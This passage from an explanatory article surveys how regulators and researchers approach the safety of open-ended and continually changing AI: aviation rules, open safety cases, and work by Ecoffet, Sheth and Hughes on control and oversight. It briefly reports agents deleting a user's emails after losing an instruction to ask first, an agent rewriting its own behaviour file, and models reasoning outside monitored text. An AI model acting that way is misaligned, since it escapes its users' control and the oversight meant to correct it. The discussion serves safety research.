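These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

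Aviation regulators distinguish more sharply between AI that is fixed by the time it operates and AI that keeps changing in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls the first learned AI and the second learning AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish training before approval and leaves learning in flight for later work.

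If a learned system is frozen after training, the regulator can treat each new version as a change to the aircraft's design, which aviation already has procedures for. A system that keeps learning would need some assurance that continues during flight. Freezing makes sense where a single failure can kill hundreds of people and conditions such as the physics of flight change little. The case for it is weaker in a hospital, where patients and treatments change all the time.

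### A safety case that stays open

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. For a system that changes, they would have to record what each part of the argument depends on, and reopen that part when something it depends on changes. A short safety case for the triage model might look like this:

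| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes dangerous errors with fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 | 2,995 tests without a failure | Any change to the weights |
| Current patients resemble those in the test | A monthly comparison of ages, complaints and means of arrival | A new disease, or patients from a second town |
| Nurses catch most of the model's remaining errors | A trial in which nurses reviewed its answers | An update that changes the kinds of errors it makes |
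| The hospital can restore the previous version within an hour | A practice run | A change to the hospital's software |

Most changes affect only some of the claims in the safety case, so the hospital doesn't have to test everything again. If patients start to arrive from a second town, it doesn't have to repeat the practice run. But it may have to repeat the trial with nurses after an update that makes the model more accurate, because the nurses learned to catch the old version's errors. A hospital would miss this if its safety case covered only the model and not the people who use it.

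A claim can also lose support when neither the system nor the argument has changed. Suppose a developer argues that its next model will be safe because people can read the model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions. The AI Security Institute's finding that newer models can do more without written reasoning weakens that claim. The safety case therefore has to include a deadline for rechecking such assumptions.

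A safety case does not require anyone to predict the system's outputs, but it is hard to make complete because it covers only the failures its writers thought of. A safety case for Composer, for example, would probably not have included broken tool calls until the model had learned to make them.

### Control and creativity

All the responses so far assume that the developer can describe the changes to expect, or at least the kinds of failure to look for. But developers build open-ended systems in the hope of getting things that nobody could describe beforehand. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this a fundamental tension between creativity and control in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*.

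They locate the problem in the indirect way a designer influences such a system. In ordinary training, a developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the developer sets up conditions that might lead to something good, as a government does when it regulates an economy or decides how to fund research. Ecoffet and colleagues separate three levels at which the result can depart from what the developer wanted:

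- **The ideal objective** is what the developer has in mind, including that nobody gets hurt.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the search actually favours, such as survival in a simulated world.
- **The agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn and have goals of their own.

Biological evolution illustrates the gaps. Its explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, and human desires are only rough proxies for that. Hunger once helped people survive, but in rich countries obesity now kills more people than starvation does. People also use birth control, which works directly against the incentive to reproduce.

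In an open-ended system, some departures from the explicit incentives may be desirable, although researchers who want to control AI from the top down would treat them as failures. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including art, justice and love, exists because humans don't devote themselves entirely to reproduction. The possibility of desirable departures makes safety harder to specify, because a developer can't simply forbid them all and has to tell good ones from bad ones after they appear.

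People have had mixed success at controlling other open-ended processes. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and foxes in one experiment became tame within 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape the products of evolution afterwards. Attempts to intervene in whole ecosystems have gone worse. People released cane toads in Australia to solve a particular problem, but the toads did great damage without solving it. An open-ended AI system is more like selective breeding while it runs in a sealed simulation, because people can choose which agents to keep, but it becomes more like the release of the toads once its products interact with the outside world.

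Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations but suggest experiments. One is to run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies produce similar results, an observer might be able to predict the kind of result, if not the details. Pelleriti and colleagues did a small-scale version of this when they tried to repeat breakthroughs.

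Another proposal, selective discovery, is to find good designs without trying a catastrophic one. As a simple benchmark, a robot might have to discover as many new ways of moving as possible without driving into a wall. The system has to recognise a dangerous design before trying it, not just avoid one as the final result, so it needs a prediction of at least one property of each candidate. A simulator can often predict a crash, but predicting the danger of a new chemical or a persuasive argument is much harder, because people may not know what makes it dangerous until someone has used it.

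### The argument for safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. Their paper first appeared in 2025. They start from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues and add a measure of harm. If h(A_T) is the harm from the artefact at a later time T, and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t, the estimated risk is

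R_t(A_T) = E[ h(A_T) | M_t ]

An artefact is acceptably safe if this estimate is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails over time when a nearer artefact meets the threshold and a later one does not. Suppose ε is 0.001, and in January an observer estimates a risk of 0.0004 for February's artefact and 0.003 for December's. The observer could approve the system for a month but not for a year. The formula could therefore be used to set something like an expiry date on approvals.

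Sheth and colleagues conclude from the novelty condition that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, and that this limits anyone's ability to foresee harm. The unpredictability follows from the definition, but the limit on foreseeing harm needs a further premise. An observer may be unable to predict the next artefact and still know that it will be harmless. For example, a system that invents chess openings could surprise grandmasters forever without hurting anyone. Whether novelty is dangerous depends on what the artefacts can do and where people use them. Sheth and colleagues recognise this when they accept more freedom for art and games than for robotics or drug discovery.

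They also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives an observer some basis for prediction. The difference is real but one of degree, as Composer's unforeseen tricks show.

The practical examples come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts and files. It is not fully open-ended, but it can keep changing. In one reported case, an agent was working through a user's inbox when its memory filled up. The software shortened the record of the conversation and dropped the instruction to ask before acting. The agent then started deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another case, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and people noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

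Both cases are single reports, so they can't show how common such failures are, but they do show that a limit has to be kept where the system can't change it. An instruction to ask first failed when it was stored in a memory that the software could shorten. If the email service had required the user's confirmation before deleting anything, the agent's loss of memory would have mattered much less. An engineer could have built in that requirement without predicting anything about the agent's plans.

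Sheth and colleagues propose several measures for open-ended systems, and these differ in how much prediction they need.

| Measure | How it would work | What someone has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | The system works in a sealed environment and can't act outside it | Which routes lead out |
| Novelty or complexity budget | Each artefact may differ from earlier ones only by a set amount | How much change people can keep up with |
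| Search near known safe behaviour | The system rejects candidates too far from ones already judged safe | Whether similar artefacts carry similar risks |
| Layered oversight | Cheap monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to better ones | What a doubtful case looks like |
| Extrapolation of risk | Another system simulates where the search may lead | The future artefacts themselves, at least roughly |

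The last measure is the most ambitious and the hardest to reconcile with open-endedness, because if a simulator could predict a system's future artefacts well, the system would no longer be producing anything new to that simulator. The first measure, restriction, requires the least knowledge of the artefacts. But an artefact is useful only when it leaves the sealed environment, even if only as text that someone reads, so restriction mostly postpones judging whether the artefact is safe.

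The measures in the middle depend on distance, and a small distance does not guarantee a small effect, as with the harmless-looking workflow in Shao and colleagues' test. A budget limits how fast the system changes more than how dangerous it becomes, but it can still give people time to examine each step.

Sheth and colleagues argue, with examples but no proof, that speed, novelty and safety form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two must worsen the third. OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. A trade-off between speed and safety would explain this, but careless engineering that more effort would have fixed could explain it equally well. AlphaEvolve is a partial counterexample, since a faster search doesn't make its matrix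 results harder to check. The trade-off is probably strongest where checking an artefact takes much longer than producing it.

Sheth and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, to which they reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely supervised run. The second is that open-ended methods can make AI safer, for example by inventing attacks that reveal a model's weaknesses. They accept this, but say that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. The third is that open-ended systems can't be constrained effectively, or can't be constrained without losing what makes them useful. They answer that studying the risks early can preserve the benefits and prevent a harsher reaction later. This is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the constraints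 will work.

### Designing systems that people can follow

Hughes and colleagues agree that open-ended systems carry serious risks and that researchers should work on safety while developing them. They differ in making human understanding part of such a system's purpose. If its artefacts become too complex for people to learn from, people can no longer oversee it properly, and by the definition it is no longer open-ended for them. They conclude that any open-ended system worth building should ensure that human observers can keep learning from what it produces.

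Hughes and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The first is to explain the artefacts with automated interpretability, in which AI systems describe the workings of other AI systems. The explanations would have to improve as the system does, and they concede that this would require something close to a universal explainer. The second is to prefer designs that are easier to interpret, or whose purpose includes teaching people. Grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero, so such teaching is possible, at least with a frozen program.

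This answers part of Sheth and colleagues' worry. If people keep learning from the system, their estimate of its risk should improve, and they can renew or withdraw an approval on better grounds. But the definition alone gives little protection. Learnability requires only that more observation reduces the observer's error, by any amount. An observer whose error falls by 1% a year meets the condition but may still learn far too slowly to prevent harm. If a system becomes too strange for people to learn from, it is no longer open-ended for them, but it keeps running. A developer who wanted that protection would have to measure people's understanding regularly and pause the system when their understanding fell below a set level.

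People may understand an open-ended system and still be unable to control it. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system towards a goal without losing its open-endedness. Even someone who could direct one would need to know which of its many products deserve attention, so Hughes and colleagues want the system to alert users to unexpected and possibly important artefacts. Users would then depend on the system to identify what is important. If it uses a language model to stand in for human interests, as OMNI does, people may never see an artefact that the model rates as uninteresting, even if it is dangerous.

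A developer could decide when to pause a system based on how well people understand it. Before each new stage, reviewers would predict a few properties that matter for safety, such as whether the next designs will stay within their permitted uses, without having to predict every new artefact. The developer would then compare the predictions with what the system produced, and let it continue only while the reviewers' errors stayed below a limit. This would be slow, and reviewers might predict well for many rounds before a sudden change. It would at least give the developer a reason to stop based on measurement, even if the system's own scores were still rising.
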